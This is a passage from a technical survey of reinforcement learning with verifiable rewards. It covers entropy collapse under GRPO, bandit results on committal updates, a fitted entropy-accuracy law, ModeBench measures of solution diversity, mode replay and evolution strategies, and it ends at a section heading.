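Exact natural gradient averages over all possible responses, but a real group contains only a handful. If concentration occurs under natural gradient in practice, it must therefore come from sampling noise. Suppose two strategies are equally likely and six of the eight responses in a group are correct. The six split evenly between the strategies in only 31% of such groups, and in the rest one strategy receives more of the update by chance.

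*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* tested this on a small softmax policy with three correct outputs, all equally likely at the start. GRPO amplified whichever output it happened to sample more often, and the policy collapsed onto a single output determined by chance. The paper compares the process to a Pólya urn, in which one draws balls at random and adds more of the colors drawn. Early draws matter most because the urn still holds few balls. But in the standard two-color urn, the proportions settle at a random value and neither color disappears, so the analogy explains how early luck persists better than it explains total collapse.

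The idea is older than RLVR and comes from research on *bandits*, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among the same few actions, or arms. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a bandit with one arm that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 0. Their learner sampled an arm, subtracted a fixed baseline from the reward and took a natural-gradient step based on that one sample. With a baseline of −1, even the zero-reward arm has an advantage of +1, so choosing it makes the learner more likely to choose it again, which they call *committal* behavior. They did 100 runs at each of three step sizes, and the learner settled on the zero-reward arm in 5%, 14% and 22% of them, from the smallest step size to the largest.

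A baseline closer to the average reward can help keep the policy from settling on a worse arm. In another experiment, Chung and colleagues used arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and gave the best arm a starting probability of only 0.6%. With the baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates, some of the 15 runs settled on the 0.7 arm, because that baseline can fall below 0.7. With the policy's current average reward as the baseline, all 15 moved towards the best arm. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) showed that this baseline can ensure convergence to the best policy even when natural gradient uses samples. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which estimates the policy's current average reward.

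Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, compared the update rules with and without sampling, in a setting where every arm gives a positive reward and the learner uses no baseline. With exact gradients, plain and natural gradient both find the best arm, and natural gradient is exponentially faster. When each step relies on a sampled arm, plain gradient still converges to the best arm, but natural gradient can converge to any arm, including the worst, because it raises the sampled arm's probability so sharply that the learner may never try the others again. They also prove that, without outside information about which arm is best, an algorithm that converges faster than plain gradient's rate of $1/t$ must sometimes fail to find the best arm.

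So natural gradient, which preserves ratios when gradients are exact, is the riskier rule when they are estimated from samples. But these theorems are about settling on an arm with a lower reward, and Mei and colleagues assume a single best arm and rewards without noise. A flawed strategy that always reaches the correct answer gets the same reward as a sound one. That reward is above the group mean whenever another response in the group fails, so subtracting the mean doesn't stop training from reinforcing the flawed strategy.

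### Why a lost strategy rarely returns

A strategy with share $s$ appears at least once in a group of eight responses with probability $1-(1-s)^8$. This probability is 94% at a share of 0.30, about 8% at 0.01, and under 1% at 0.001. More sampling raises these chances, but a rare strategy can still be missed. D'Aliberti and colleagues went through their training prompts eight times, sampling 16 responses per prompt each time, for a total of 128 per prompt. If its share stayed constant, a strategy at 0.01 would have a 72% chance of appearing at least once in those 128 responses, and one at 0.001 would have a 12% chance.

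A rare correct strategy gains nothing from being sampled unless another response in the group fails. In the running example, all eight responses are correct in 6% of groups at the start, in 43% once the failure rate has fallen to 10%, and in 92% once it has fallen to 1%. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so the leading strategy can't extend its lead on that prompt either. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' Dr. GRPO runs, only 16% of updates on average contained both correct and incorrect responses, and on Python tasks only 2% did.

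They also prove that the expected size of the update to a strategy's logit is at most $2B\,p(1-p)$, where $B$ is the largest possible advantage. When $p$ is small, this bound is roughly proportional to $p$. This holds even if a lone success gets a large advantage, because such successes also become rarer in proportion to $p$.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* describes the loss as irreversible. This is nearly true in a model with separate logits, though a strategy with any probability left can still appear by chance. In a language model, a strategy can also recover through shared weights. A sound method that keeps earning reward on problems where the flawed one fails may become more likely on the original prompt, even without appearing there. But the flawed method can spread between prompts in the same way.

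### When sound reasoning succeeds more often

The example assumed equal success rates, which real strategies seldom have. If the flawed strategy succeeds 90% of the time and the sound one always does, the average reward is 0.66, and the logit changes are 0.096 for the flawed strategy and 0.102 for the sound one. The sound strategy therefore gains on the flawed one from the first update, even though its share starts 10 percentage points lower. Barzdukas and colleagues prove more generally that under exact gradient ascent, the share of every behavior with less than the highest expected reward goes to zero, whatever the starting shares. This is a good reason to doubt that early flaws usually persist.

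Smaller differences in reliability take longer to matter. If the flawed strategy succeeds more than about 92% of the time, its lead grows at first, and the sound strategy overtakes it later. At a 95% success rate, the sound strategy moves ahead at about $t = 22$, when failures outside the two strategies have fallen to 3%. At 99%, it moves ahead at about $t = 205$, and the flawed strategy's lead peaks at about 62% to 36%. In both cases the sound strategy never becomes rare, so training has plenty of chances to reinforce it.

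A sound strategy fares much worse if it starts out rare. Suppose it begins at 1% and the flawed strategy begins at 69% and succeeds 90% of the time. The expected updates still favor the sound strategy in the end, but under plain gradient its share first falls to about 0.04%. At that level, only 0.3% of groups of eight would contain it, and it would not catch up until roughly $t = 30{,}000$. Exact natural gradient would bring the two level at about $t = 42$, because it compares success rates without weighting them by shares. The expectation argument therefore requires the model to keep sampling the better strategy, and the update rule determines how strict that condition is.

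A strategy's growth also depends on its success rate on the training prompts, rather than on other prompts. Barzdukas and colleagues showed this with the language model Gemma 3 1B. They first trained it to answer as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. The questions were the same under both labels. They then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers regardless of name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions.

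## Measurements: how entropy falls in ordinary training runs

Only measurement can show how fast entropy falls in practice, because the covariance rule describes only what should make it fall. Cui and colleagues did the broadest set of runs, training 11 base models (pretrained models without further tuning) on mathematics and programming problems. The models had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families. The researchers used the ordinary clipping limit of 0.2, did not penalize movement away from the starting model, and discarded prompts on which every response earned the same reward.

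Each run lasted 2,400 updates. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in validation accuracy came in the first 200 updates. By update 800, those shares had reached 94% and 93%, so the last two-thirds of training added little. These percentages are relative to each run's own total change, so they don't measure how far entropy fell.

### The fitted law

Cui and colleagues also plotted validation accuracy $R$ against entropy $H$ over the course of each run. A curve with two fitted coefficients described the points closely, for every model and task they tried:

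$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Suppose $a$ is 20 percentage points and $b$ is 60. The formula gives an accuracy of 27% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 36% at 0.2, and 39% at 0.05. Entropy cannot go below zero, where the formula gives its maximum accuracy of $b - a$, or 40%. A model at 0.05 nats can therefore gain only about one more point, however long it trains.

Cui and colleagues used the law to forecast the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models. They fitted $a$ and $b$ to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200. The average error (root mean square) was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. For the final score alone, the errors were 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

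Those errors are small, but the forecast is easier than it sounds. The formula calculates scores from entropy, so predicting the score at a later step requires knowing or assuming the entropy at that step. Scores also change little after the early rise, so a forecast of no further change from some early point might do fairly well too. The exponential shape is hard to confirm. Between 0 and 0.37 nats, which covers the whole fall in entropy in one of the runs described below, the curve differs from a straight line by at most 5% of the total change.

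The coefficients seem to depend more on the model and the data than on the algorithm. Qwen2.5-7B followed the same curve under three training algorithms, but the curve changed with the training data. Within the Qwen2.5 family, both coefficients changed smoothly with model size, so one could in principle estimate a large model's ceiling from smaller models. Cui and colleagues limit the law to training without measures to control entropy, and they note that other groups saw entropy behave differently with other starting models or off-policy data.

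### Testing the covariance rule

Cui and colleagues tested their rule by training Qwen2.5-7B with strictly on-policy GRPO. They treated each whole response as a single action, calculated the covariance within the group of responses to each prompt, and averaged over prompts. The covariance and the fall in entropy per step followed similar curves. Both were large at first, then settled at a lower level, and the covariance stayed positive throughout.

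Jin, Gao and colleagues (2026; first posted November 2025) got a very different result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They computed the rank correlation between the covariance over tokens and the fall in entropy at each step. A rank correlation is 1 if larger covariances always go with larger falls and 0 if the two are unrelated. The rule predicts a positive value. In ordinary GRPO training, with one or four updates per batch and either version of the formula, the four values were between −0.08 and −0.04.

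| | Cui and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | Hao and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action | Whole response | Token | Token |
| Compared with | Change in average entropy | Change in average entropy | Entropy change of individual tokens |
| Method | Curves side by side | Rank correlation over steps | Rank correlation over tokens |
| Result | Similar curves | −0.08 to −0.04 | 0.04 to 0.08 |

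Plotting two curves side by side shows whether the quantities share a slow trend. A shared trend is fairly weak evidence that one drives the other, because many quantities in a training run start high and level off, including the gain in reward per update. Cui and colleagues also divided each response's log-probability by its length, a step that is not in the theorem, and compared the result with average token entropy. The theorem for whole responses concerns the entropy over whole responses, which moves together with average token entropy only if response length stays about the same.

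A rank correlation over single steps is a much harder test, perhaps too hard. In Jin and colleagues' run with one update per batch, entropy fell from about 0.37 to 0.12 nats in 400 steps, an average of 0.0006 per step. The single-step changes they plotted reach hundredths of a nat. If each step's entropy is measured on a fresh batch of prompts, as is usual, most of that variation may just reflect which prompts were in the batch. With 400 steps, correlations of this size are also hard to distinguish from zero, so their negative signs mean little.

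The covariance is also noisy. At the first step of one of Cui and colleagues' runs, it averaged 0.003 over all tokens. The top 2% of tokens averaged 1.385, which alone would contribute 0.028 to the overall average, so the 0.003 is what remains after larger positive and negative terms mostly cancel.

Jin and colleagues suspect the optimizer, because they trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, whereas the derivation assumes plain gradient steps. They did not test this directly by repeating the runs with plain gradient steps.

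Hao and colleagues' results count against that explanation. Their estimate also assumes plain gradient steps, yet its rank correlation with the measured entropy change of individual tokens was 0.61 to 0.72 in GRPO runs on three models, while the covariance had almost no correlation with it. If they also trained with AdamW, as is usual, the optimizer can't be the main problem. A more likely cause is that the covariance used in practice mixes tokens from the whole batch, while the covariance in the theorem compares alternative tokens at one position.

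Cui and colleagues' test therefore supports the rule as an account of the overall trend in one model. The other two tests show that the batch covariance does not reliably predict how entropy will change at the next step or at a given token. None of them checks the theorem itself, because that would require knowing the advantages of tokens the model never sampled.

### What speeds the fall

Jin and colleagues also varied the training conditions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with 16 responses per prompt, then repeated some of the experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the results of making more updates from each batch. Accuracy and pass@64 are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

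| Updates per batch | Qwen: final entropy | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: pass@64 | Llama: final entropy | Llama: accuracy | Llama: pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 0.136 | 26.0% | 53.7% |
| 2 | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% | 0.050 | 22.3% | 57.4% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 0.038 | 21.4% | 57.4% |

More updates per batch lowered the final entropy of both models and raised the reward on the training problems, with little or no benefit on the benchmarks. Splitting a batch into four quadruples the number of updates made from the same responses, so the faster fall in entropy may come from the number of updates as much as from the age of the samples. In runs with a higher upper clipping limit, where entropy rose, extra updates made it rise faster, so they seem to amplify whatever change is already under way.

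As entropy fell, performance changed differently in the two models. In Qwen, pass@64 fell, as one would expect if the model was losing alternatives. In Llama, pass@64 rose but accuracy on a single attempt dropped.

Final entropy was also lower when the training data was less diverse. Jin and colleagues made smaller training sets in two ways, by choosing problems at random and by keeping only the largest clusters of similar problems. Entropy ended at 0.118 with the full set, about 0.09 with 1,246 problems and under 0.03 with 616. At four of the five sizes, the clustered set gave lower entropy than the random one, but usually by a small margin. Size had a larger effect, but repetition could account for much of it, because in runs of equal length the model would see each of 616 problems about 28 times as often as each problem in the full set.

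The largest differences in entropy came from the sign of the advantage. Jin and colleagues trained one Qwen model only on tokens with positive or zero advantage and another only on tokens with negative or zero advantage. Final entropy was 0.015 in the first and 0.884 in the second, more than twice the starting value. The corresponding values for Llama were 0.028 and 2.18. Hao and colleagues saw the same contrast.

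The covariance rule doesn't explain this contrast. Suppose the more likely tokens at some position lead to success more often. Training only on correct responses pushes those tokens up more than the others, and training only on wrong responses pushes them down less. The covariance between log-probability and advantage is positive in both cases, so entropy should fall in both runs. Jin and colleagues argue instead that the model samples likely tokens more often, so positive updates mostly strengthen them and negative updates mostly weaken them. But on fresh samples this effect cancels to first order, by the neutrality identity that Luo and colleagues proved. The contrast probably comes from something the first-order rule leaves out, such as stale samples, shared weights or the optimizer.

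### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave its correct responses a higher average log-probability per token than its wrong ones. After GRPO, both averages were higher and the gap between them was smaller. Jin and colleagues describe this as overconfidence and worse calibration. The effect was stronger when they deliberately lowered entropy and weaker when they rewarded it. Llama showed the same pattern after GRPO.

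Part of this result follows from arithmetic. The average of $-\log \pi$ over a model's own samples is its entropy, so when entropy falls, the average log-probability must rise. The gap between correct and wrong responses must also shrink once entropy is very low. If half the responses are wrong and the overall average is −0.018, the averages for the two groups can differ by at most about 0.036. The finding still matters in practice because a collapsed model's token probabilities are little help in detecting wrong answers. However, token probabilities are not estimates of the chance that an answer is correct, and measuring calibration in the usual sense would require comparing such estimates with how often the model is right.

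### Accuracy without a fall in entropy

Jin and colleagues found that accuracy can rise without a lasting drop in entropy. They trained a model with an entropy bonus whose weight increases whenever entropy is below a target and decreases whenever it is above. They set the target to 0.3657 nats, the model's entropy before training. Entropy first dropped sharply, then climbed back and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising, from 10% before training to 34%, slightly above the 31% that GRPO reached without the bonus.

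According to the fitted curve, a model that returns to its starting entropy should also return to its starting accuracy, but this model did not. The result doesn't refute the law as a description of uncontrolled runs, which is all that Cui and colleagues claim for it. It contradicts their stronger statement that the model trades entropy for performance, at least if the trade is supposed to happen at a fixed rate. The temporary loss of entropy early in the run may have helped, but the model did not need to stay at low entropy to keep its gains.

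Entropy was also a poor predictor of scores across training methods. For the Qwen models, its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and +0.63 on IF-Eval, which tests whether models follow instructions. On the five mathematics benchmarks, it ranged from −0.15 to +0.42. For Llama, the correlation on IF-Eval was −0.83, opposite in sign to the Qwen result, though that figure comes from only six trained models.

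### Longer supervised training beforehand

Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model to imitate worked solutions, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, studied how the length of this stage affects the reinforcement learning that follows. They fine-tuned two programming models on 5,000 problems, saved copies after different numbers of passes through the data, and gave each copy the same 400 steps of GRPO. The figures below are averages over three repetitions, and the entropies were measured before GRPO.

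| Passes | Qwen 3B: entropy | Qwen 3B: pass@1 before GRPO | Qwen 3B: peak pass@10 during GRPO | DeepSeek 6.7B: entropy | DeepSeek 6.7B: pass@1 before GRPO | DeepSeek 6.7B: peak pass@10 during GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 0.399 | 35.1% | 86.1% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 0.274 | 38.3% | 89.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 0.285 | 41.3% | 88.1% |
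| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 0.185 | 41.3% | 88.8% |

In the Qwen model, longer supervised training improved pass@1 but made the model a worse starting point for GRPO, so the copy with the best pass@1 was the worst one to train further. GRPO also widened the differences in entropy between the copies. Between steps 10 and 400, the copy with one pass of supervised training lost 37% of its entropy and the copy with 5.8 passes lost 78%, even though all the runs used a raised upper clipping limit. In the DeepSeek model, entropy before GRPO fell by more than half across the copies, but this did not harm the results.

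Aphale and Liu attribute the difference between the models to groups whose responses are all right or all wrong, which provide no training signal. With eight responses per group, more than half of all groups are like this if the model's success rate is below 8.3%. In one repetition, the success rate of the Qwen copy with 5.8 passes fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200, a rate at which 85% of groups would give no signal. DeepSeek started at 35% or more, far above the threshold.

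This explains why the Qwen copy did not recover, but not why its success rate fell. Low entropy makes responses similar but does not make them wrong, and a group without a signal does not change the policy. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover momentum in the optimizer and weight decay gradually reduced the model's ability, but they did not test this.

Aphale and Liu's rescue attempts don't settle whether entropy was the cause. A penalty for moving away from the starting model lowered peak pass@10 for both copies they tried it on. They also retrained the 5.8-pass copy with label smoothing, which raises entropy by training the model to leave some probability on every token. Its pass@1 before GRPO tripled to 60%, but its peak pass@10 during GRPO was 21%, the lowest in the study. They conclude that entropy is necessary but not sufficient, since smoothing spreads probability over useless tokens.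 That would explain a lower pass@1, but pass@1 rose after smoothing.

The results also call for caution because the entropy figures describe only the first token after the prompt, not the average over a response. The differences between copies were also much smaller in a fuller evaluation after training, with 128 responses per problem. Pass@10 was 60% after one pass, 64% after 1.9 and 55% after 5.8. All five Qwen copies scored lower on that evaluation than they had before GRPO.

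*Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026) tested a different setting and found that starting entropy had no lasting effect on performance. It compared one high-entropy starting model with two low-entropy ones made by supervised fine-tuning. The high-entropy model kept its higher entropy through GRPO, but on a set of geometry problems the three models finished with pass@16 of 73.4%, 72.4% and 73.5%, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Together with the DeepSeek results, this suggests that long supervised training lowers entropy, but that the damage to later training depends on the model and how close it is to failing most problems.

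### Entropy and the plateau

In many of these runs, accuracy stops improving at about the time entropy runs out. The usual explanation is that a model with no entropy samples the same few solutions and has nothing new to learn from. In a case that fits this explanation well, *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports that GRPO's entropy was largely gone after around 175 steps and its test score levelled off at about the same point, while a method that kept entropy stable went on improving.

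The timing alone can't establish that low entropy causes the plateau, because success can produce both. As a model learns to solve the problems within its reach, more groups of responses receive identical rewards, which weakens the training signal. The model also produces fewer failed responses, which tend to have higher entropy than correct ones. Accuracy would then level off as entropy ran low, even if further exploration couldn't improve it.

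A curve like the fitted law can arise in the same way. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as a steady shift of probability towards strategies that earn more reward. Under certain assumptions about the starting strategies, $\log(b - R)$ is then a linear function of entropy, and Cui and colleagues' formula is the case where the slope is 1. In the model, the shift changes both reward and entropy, and neither limits the other. But the model's entropy is over strategies and the fitted law's is over tokens, so the match is only suggestive.

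An experiment that changes entropy is better evidence than a correlation, and the one by Jin and colleagues gives the exploration account little support. Their run with an entropy bonus ended with about 17 times the entropy of the GRPO run, but its average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks was 45.4%, compared with 45.0% for GRPO. The same factor seems to have limited both models. The method in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* did better, though it may have helped in ways other than preserving exploration.

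It's also possible that neither experiment preserved the right kind of variety. Jin and colleagues found that entropy had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the share of distinct word sequences in the model's responses, but that share only measures variety in wording. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* gives an example in which token entropy rises from 6.85 to 7.27 while entropy over strategies falls from 2.77 to 2.14. Someone who tracked only token entropy during training would miss this drop in the variety of strategies.

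## Experiments that count distinct correct solutions

To count strategies, researchers need a rule for deciding when two correct responses are different. Token entropy can be computed without such a rule, so it is easy to log, but it mixes uncertainty about the method with uncertainty about everything else the model writes. In 2026 several groups either tried to separate these two kinds of uncertainty or ignored entropy and counted solutions directly.

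### What goes into token entropy

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, divide the vocabulary into *scaffolding*, meaning connectives such as "so" and "wait" plus formatting, and *content*, meaning everything else. If $s$ is the probability that the next token is scaffolding, the entropy at that position is exactly

$$H = h(s) + s\,H_{\text{scaffold}} + (1-s)\,H_{\text{content}}$$

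where $h(s)$ is the uncertainty about which kind of token comes next, and the other two entropies are over the tokens within each kind.

Suppose a model writes "12" with probability 1/2 and the connectives "So" and "Wait" with probability 1/4 each. The calculation is settled, since the model never writes any other number. At another position, the model is equally likely to write "12" or "7". The entropy is higher at the first position (1.04 nats) than at the second (0.69 nats), although the result is still open only at the second.

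In a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model solving GSM8K problems, content accounted for 62% of the average entropy. The rest came from whether to write a connective or formatting token and which one to choose. A training run could therefore lose a good deal of entropy just by settling on a fixed layout.

The fall in entropy usually seems to be mostly in content rather than scaffolding, though the evidence is thin. In two training runs on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, entropy fell by about 0.13 nats, and about 90% of the fall was in content. The fall was smaller than the 0.15-nat threshold Papamichalis and Ruane had set in advance, and entropy barely moved in six runs on smaller models.

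Removing the scaffolding from token entropy does not leave a measure of strategies. The remaining content includes variable names and ordinary words, and the removed connectives can affect the strategy. For example, "wait" often starts a second look at an earlier step. In the reasoning model, the choice of connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the next content token.

Yu and colleagues classify responses, rather than tokens, by strategy. They then compute an *effective number* of strategies, which is the exponential of the entropy of the strategies' shares among correct responses with valid reasoning. Two equally common strategies give 2, while a 90/10 split gives 1.38.

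They applied this to the models they had trained with six methods at two sizes. A judge model, which they checked against human labels, assessed the reasoning and identified the strategies. The effective number of strategies fell in every trained model with enough data to report. Models that kept more strategies also tended to solve more problems when given many attempts, but the researchers call that link exploratory.

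Total entropy was a poor guide in the same experiments. One method drove it almost to zero early in training, but the resulting models still solved 61% and 71% of the MATH500 problems they tried. Excluding failed runs, the covariance between log-probability and the change in logits correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between checkpoints in 95.5% of cases. The theory can therefore describe total entropy well without showing whether the model stopped making mistakes or stopped using some correct methods.

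### ModeBench

The ModeBench benchmark by d'Aliberti and colleagues has five kinds of task. A program checks each answer and identifies which of the possible solutions it is, so the benchmark needs no judge model.

| Task | What the model writes | When two correct answers count as different | Known solutions per problem (easiest level) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph coloring | Colors for the blank points, so that no linked points match | Any point has a different color | 4–12 |
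| Countdown | An expression that reaches a target using the given numbers | The calculations differ by more than swapping the two sides of a sum or product | 2–8 |
| Python factors | A one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | The function returns different divisors | 16–1,512 |
| MathIR | Operations from a menu that solve a linear equation | The intermediate equations differ | 5 |
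| PantryPlan | A choice of ingredients that meets nutritional limits | The sets of ingredients differ | 8–40 |

In one graph-coloring problem, three of six points already have colors. The rules allow two colors for one of the remaining points and two ways to color the other pair, so there are four solutions, each of which earns a reward of 1.

To measure variety, the researchers use *pairwise correct-mode diversity* (PCMD):

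$$\mathrm{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

where $q_c$ is the share of correct responses that give solution $c$. It equals the chance that two randomly chosen correct responses give different solutions. A model that always repeats itself scores 0, and one that divides its correct responses evenly among four solutions scores 0.75.

Suppose that before training, six of eight responses to the graph problem are correct. Four give coloring A, one gives B and one gives C. Of the 15 pairs these six responses form, 6 match and 9 differ, so the estimate is 9/15, or 0.60. After training, all eight responses are correct, with seven giving A and one giving B. Now 21 of the 28 pairs match and 7 differ, so the estimate is 7/28, or 0.25. Accuracy has risen from 75% to 100%, while the diversity estimate has fallen by more than half.

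The number of different correct solutions in each group is simpler to compute, but it also rises with accuracy. A model that is right 25% of the time and splits its correct answers evenly between two solutions finds an average of 1.31 of them in eight attempts. A model that is always right but splits its answers 90/10 finds an average of 1.57, even though its PCMD is lower (0.18, compared with 0.50 for the first model).

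### Diversity before and after training

D'Aliberti and colleagues trained three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on 384 problems per task and tested them on 128 others. They made one update from each group of 16 responses, so clipping had no effect. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-3B, they tried three training algorithms on all five tasks, with five runs of each combination. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations.

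The change was starkest in Python, where Qwen2.5-3B solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average number of correct solutions found beyond the first fell by 98–99% across the tasks, compared with 42–72% for the two larger models. Its eight responses to a Python problem were almost always eight different strings before training, but were identical by the end of all five Dr. GRPO runs.

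Drawing too few responses does not explain the loss. With 64 new responses per problem on graph coloring and PantryPlan, PCMD was lower after Dr. GRPO in all 30 runs. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, did not recover the variety either. Across six temperatures, the highest PCMD that Qwen2.5-0.5B reached on graph coloring was 0.021.

These results fit the winner-takes-all theory, in which an early lead among equally rewarded strategies keeps growing. But PCMD measures only how concentrated the solutions are, so it would fall in the same way if a solution that began in second place took over. The evidence for concentration among correct solutions is therefore stronger than the evidence that the early leader always wins.

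The tasks are also far from ordinary reasoning. The models were prompted to give only the final answer, so the benchmark mostly counts different answers rather than different ways of thinking. MathIR comes closest to counting derivations, because its answers are lists of steps. Some of the differences are minor. For example, Countdown counts (3 + 6) + 9 and 3 + (6 + 9) as different solutions.

These experiments count only correct solutions, which is their main limitation for studying flawed reasoning. The MathIR checker carries out each operation exactly, so a sequence with an illegal step gets no reward. The experiments show that training can drop good alternatives, but they can't show a flawed strategy displacing a sound one.

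### Concentration in frontier models

D'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven large commercial and open models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On most tasks, nearly all the answers were correct, but each model's answers varied little. Their diversity, expressed as an effective number of equally common solutions, $1/(1-\mathrm{PCMD})$, ranged from 1.17 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.47 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

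GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 1,024 graph-coloring attempts correctly at the third difficulty level, yet 95% of pairs of responses to the same problem gave the same coloring. If it had sampled uniformly from the correct colorings, about 19% of pairs would have matched. More attempts added few new solutions. In 512 attempts at each Python problem, it produced an average of 3.75 distinct correct solutions at the easiest level, where about 222 exist, and 1.34 at the third level, where about 355 exist.

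The researchers had no earlier versions of these models to compare with, so they can't tell how much of the concentration came from RLVR. A sensible habit, such as always returning a number's smallest divisor, may also make a capable model's answers repetitive without reducing its ability to find others. The number of distinct solutions also depended on the prompt's wording. When the researchers removed a hint about the order of operations from MathIR prompts at two difficulty levels, GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly one more distinct solution per eight correct responses.

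The models settled on partly different solutions. For all 21 pairs of models, taking four responses from each model gave more distinct solutions than taking eight from one of the two did on average. The problem therefore does not fully determine which solution a model prefers.

### Replaying one example of each solution

If solutions disappear because the model stops sampling them, training on stored copies should preserve them. D'Aliberti and colleagues tested this with a method they call *mode replay*. For each training problem, the system saves the first correct example of each distinct solution, up to 16. Each update also raises the probabilities of the saved examples for one problem, weighting them equally.

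A solution that the model found once therefore gets as much rehearsal as one it found a thousand times. In the researchers' simplified model, where each solution has its own logit, replay changes the logit of a saved solution at a rate of

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{k} - p\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of replay, $k$ the number of saved solutions and $p$ the solution's current probability. As $p$ approaches zero, this push approaches $\lambda/k$, whereas the ordinary policy-gradient update fades away. They prove that in this model no saved solution can disappear, as long as the set of saved solutions stays fixed.

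Replay improved both accuracy and diversity on average. The table shows the differences from the same training without replay, with pass@8 in percentage points.

| Model | Dr. GRPO: pass@8 | Dr. GRPO: PCMD | MaxRL: pass@8 | MaxRL: PCMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +33.7 | +0.29 | +30.7 | +0.30 |
| Falcon3-1B | +44.2 | +0.27 | +13.3 | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +27.9 | +0.13 | +15.4 | +0.09 |

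These gains are large partly because ordinary training did so badly. Replay provides a training signal even in the many groups where every response earned the same reward. Giving the ordinary runs 50% more responses, through either longer training or larger groups, did not close either gap.

Two further experiments with Qwen2.5-0.5B help explain what replay does. In one, the researchers weighted the saved solutions by how often the model found them, which restores the advantage of common solutions. Equal weighting kept 0.32 more distinct solutions per problem in eight attempts than this frequency weighting, with no clear difference in accuracy. This comparison is the study's best evidence for the feedback loop because only the link between frequency and reinforcement changed.

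In the other experiment, the system saved only the first correct solution to each problem. This increased diversity, although it might have been expected to lock in early successes. PCMD was 0.22, compared with 0.004 for ordinary training and 0.37 for full replay. Pass@8 was 71%, compared with 44% and 80%. Rehearsing one success per problem therefore provided about three-quarters of full replay's accuracy gain and more than half of its diversity gain. Perhaps the saved answers to different problems showed the model a wider range of solutions than it would otherwise have kept using, though the experiment doesn't test this.

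Replay did not always preserve variety. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with MaxRL, with one run per task. On PantryPlan, PCMD was slightly lower with replay (0.35) than without it (0.38). On MathIR, ordinary training ended with no correct answers. The model trained with replay reached a pass@8 of 74%, but it almost always used the same solution.

Some of the gain in Python also depends on which solutions count as different. For the number 18, a function that returns 2 and one that returns 9 give the same factor pair. When the researchers treated such answers as equivalent, replay's advantage fell from 0.43 to 0.08 distinct solutions per eight attempts at the second difficulty level and disappeared at the third. With different prompt wording, however, a gain of about half a solution remained at both levels.

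Penalizing movement away from the starting model can also preserve variety, but only variety that model already had. On PantryPlan, where the untrained Qwen2.5-0.5B had a PCMD of 0.91, a strong penalty preserved more diversity than replay and gave a slightly higher pass@8. On MathIR, the same penalty gave a pass@8 of 21%, against 82% for replay.

The extra solutions had some practical value. The researchers took four correct answers from each model, then removed an option from the task, such as an ingredient. On graph coloring, the chance that at least one answer still worked was 20 percentage points higher with replay than with Dr. GRPO alone. The gain was 8 to 10 points on Countdown, Python and PantryPlan, and there was almost no difference on MathIR.

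### A different update rule

In theory, how probability divides among equally rewarded strategies depends on the update rule. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with *evolution strategies*, a method that makes small random changes to a model's weights, tests each changed copy and moves the weights towards the changes that earned more reward. Both methods received rewards from a checker and about the same amount of computation.

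Models trained with GRPO on GSM8K scored below their starting models on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies raised both scores on average, but GRPO had larger average gains on a single attempt. Token entropy, tracked in one model, fell substantially under GRPO and stayed largely stable under evolution strategies.

Rewarding correct answers therefore does not necessarily reduce coverage. But pass@k does not measure how many different ways a model can solve the same problem, so these results do not show that evolution strategies preserved more of them.

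### Invalid moves and valid alternatives in mazes

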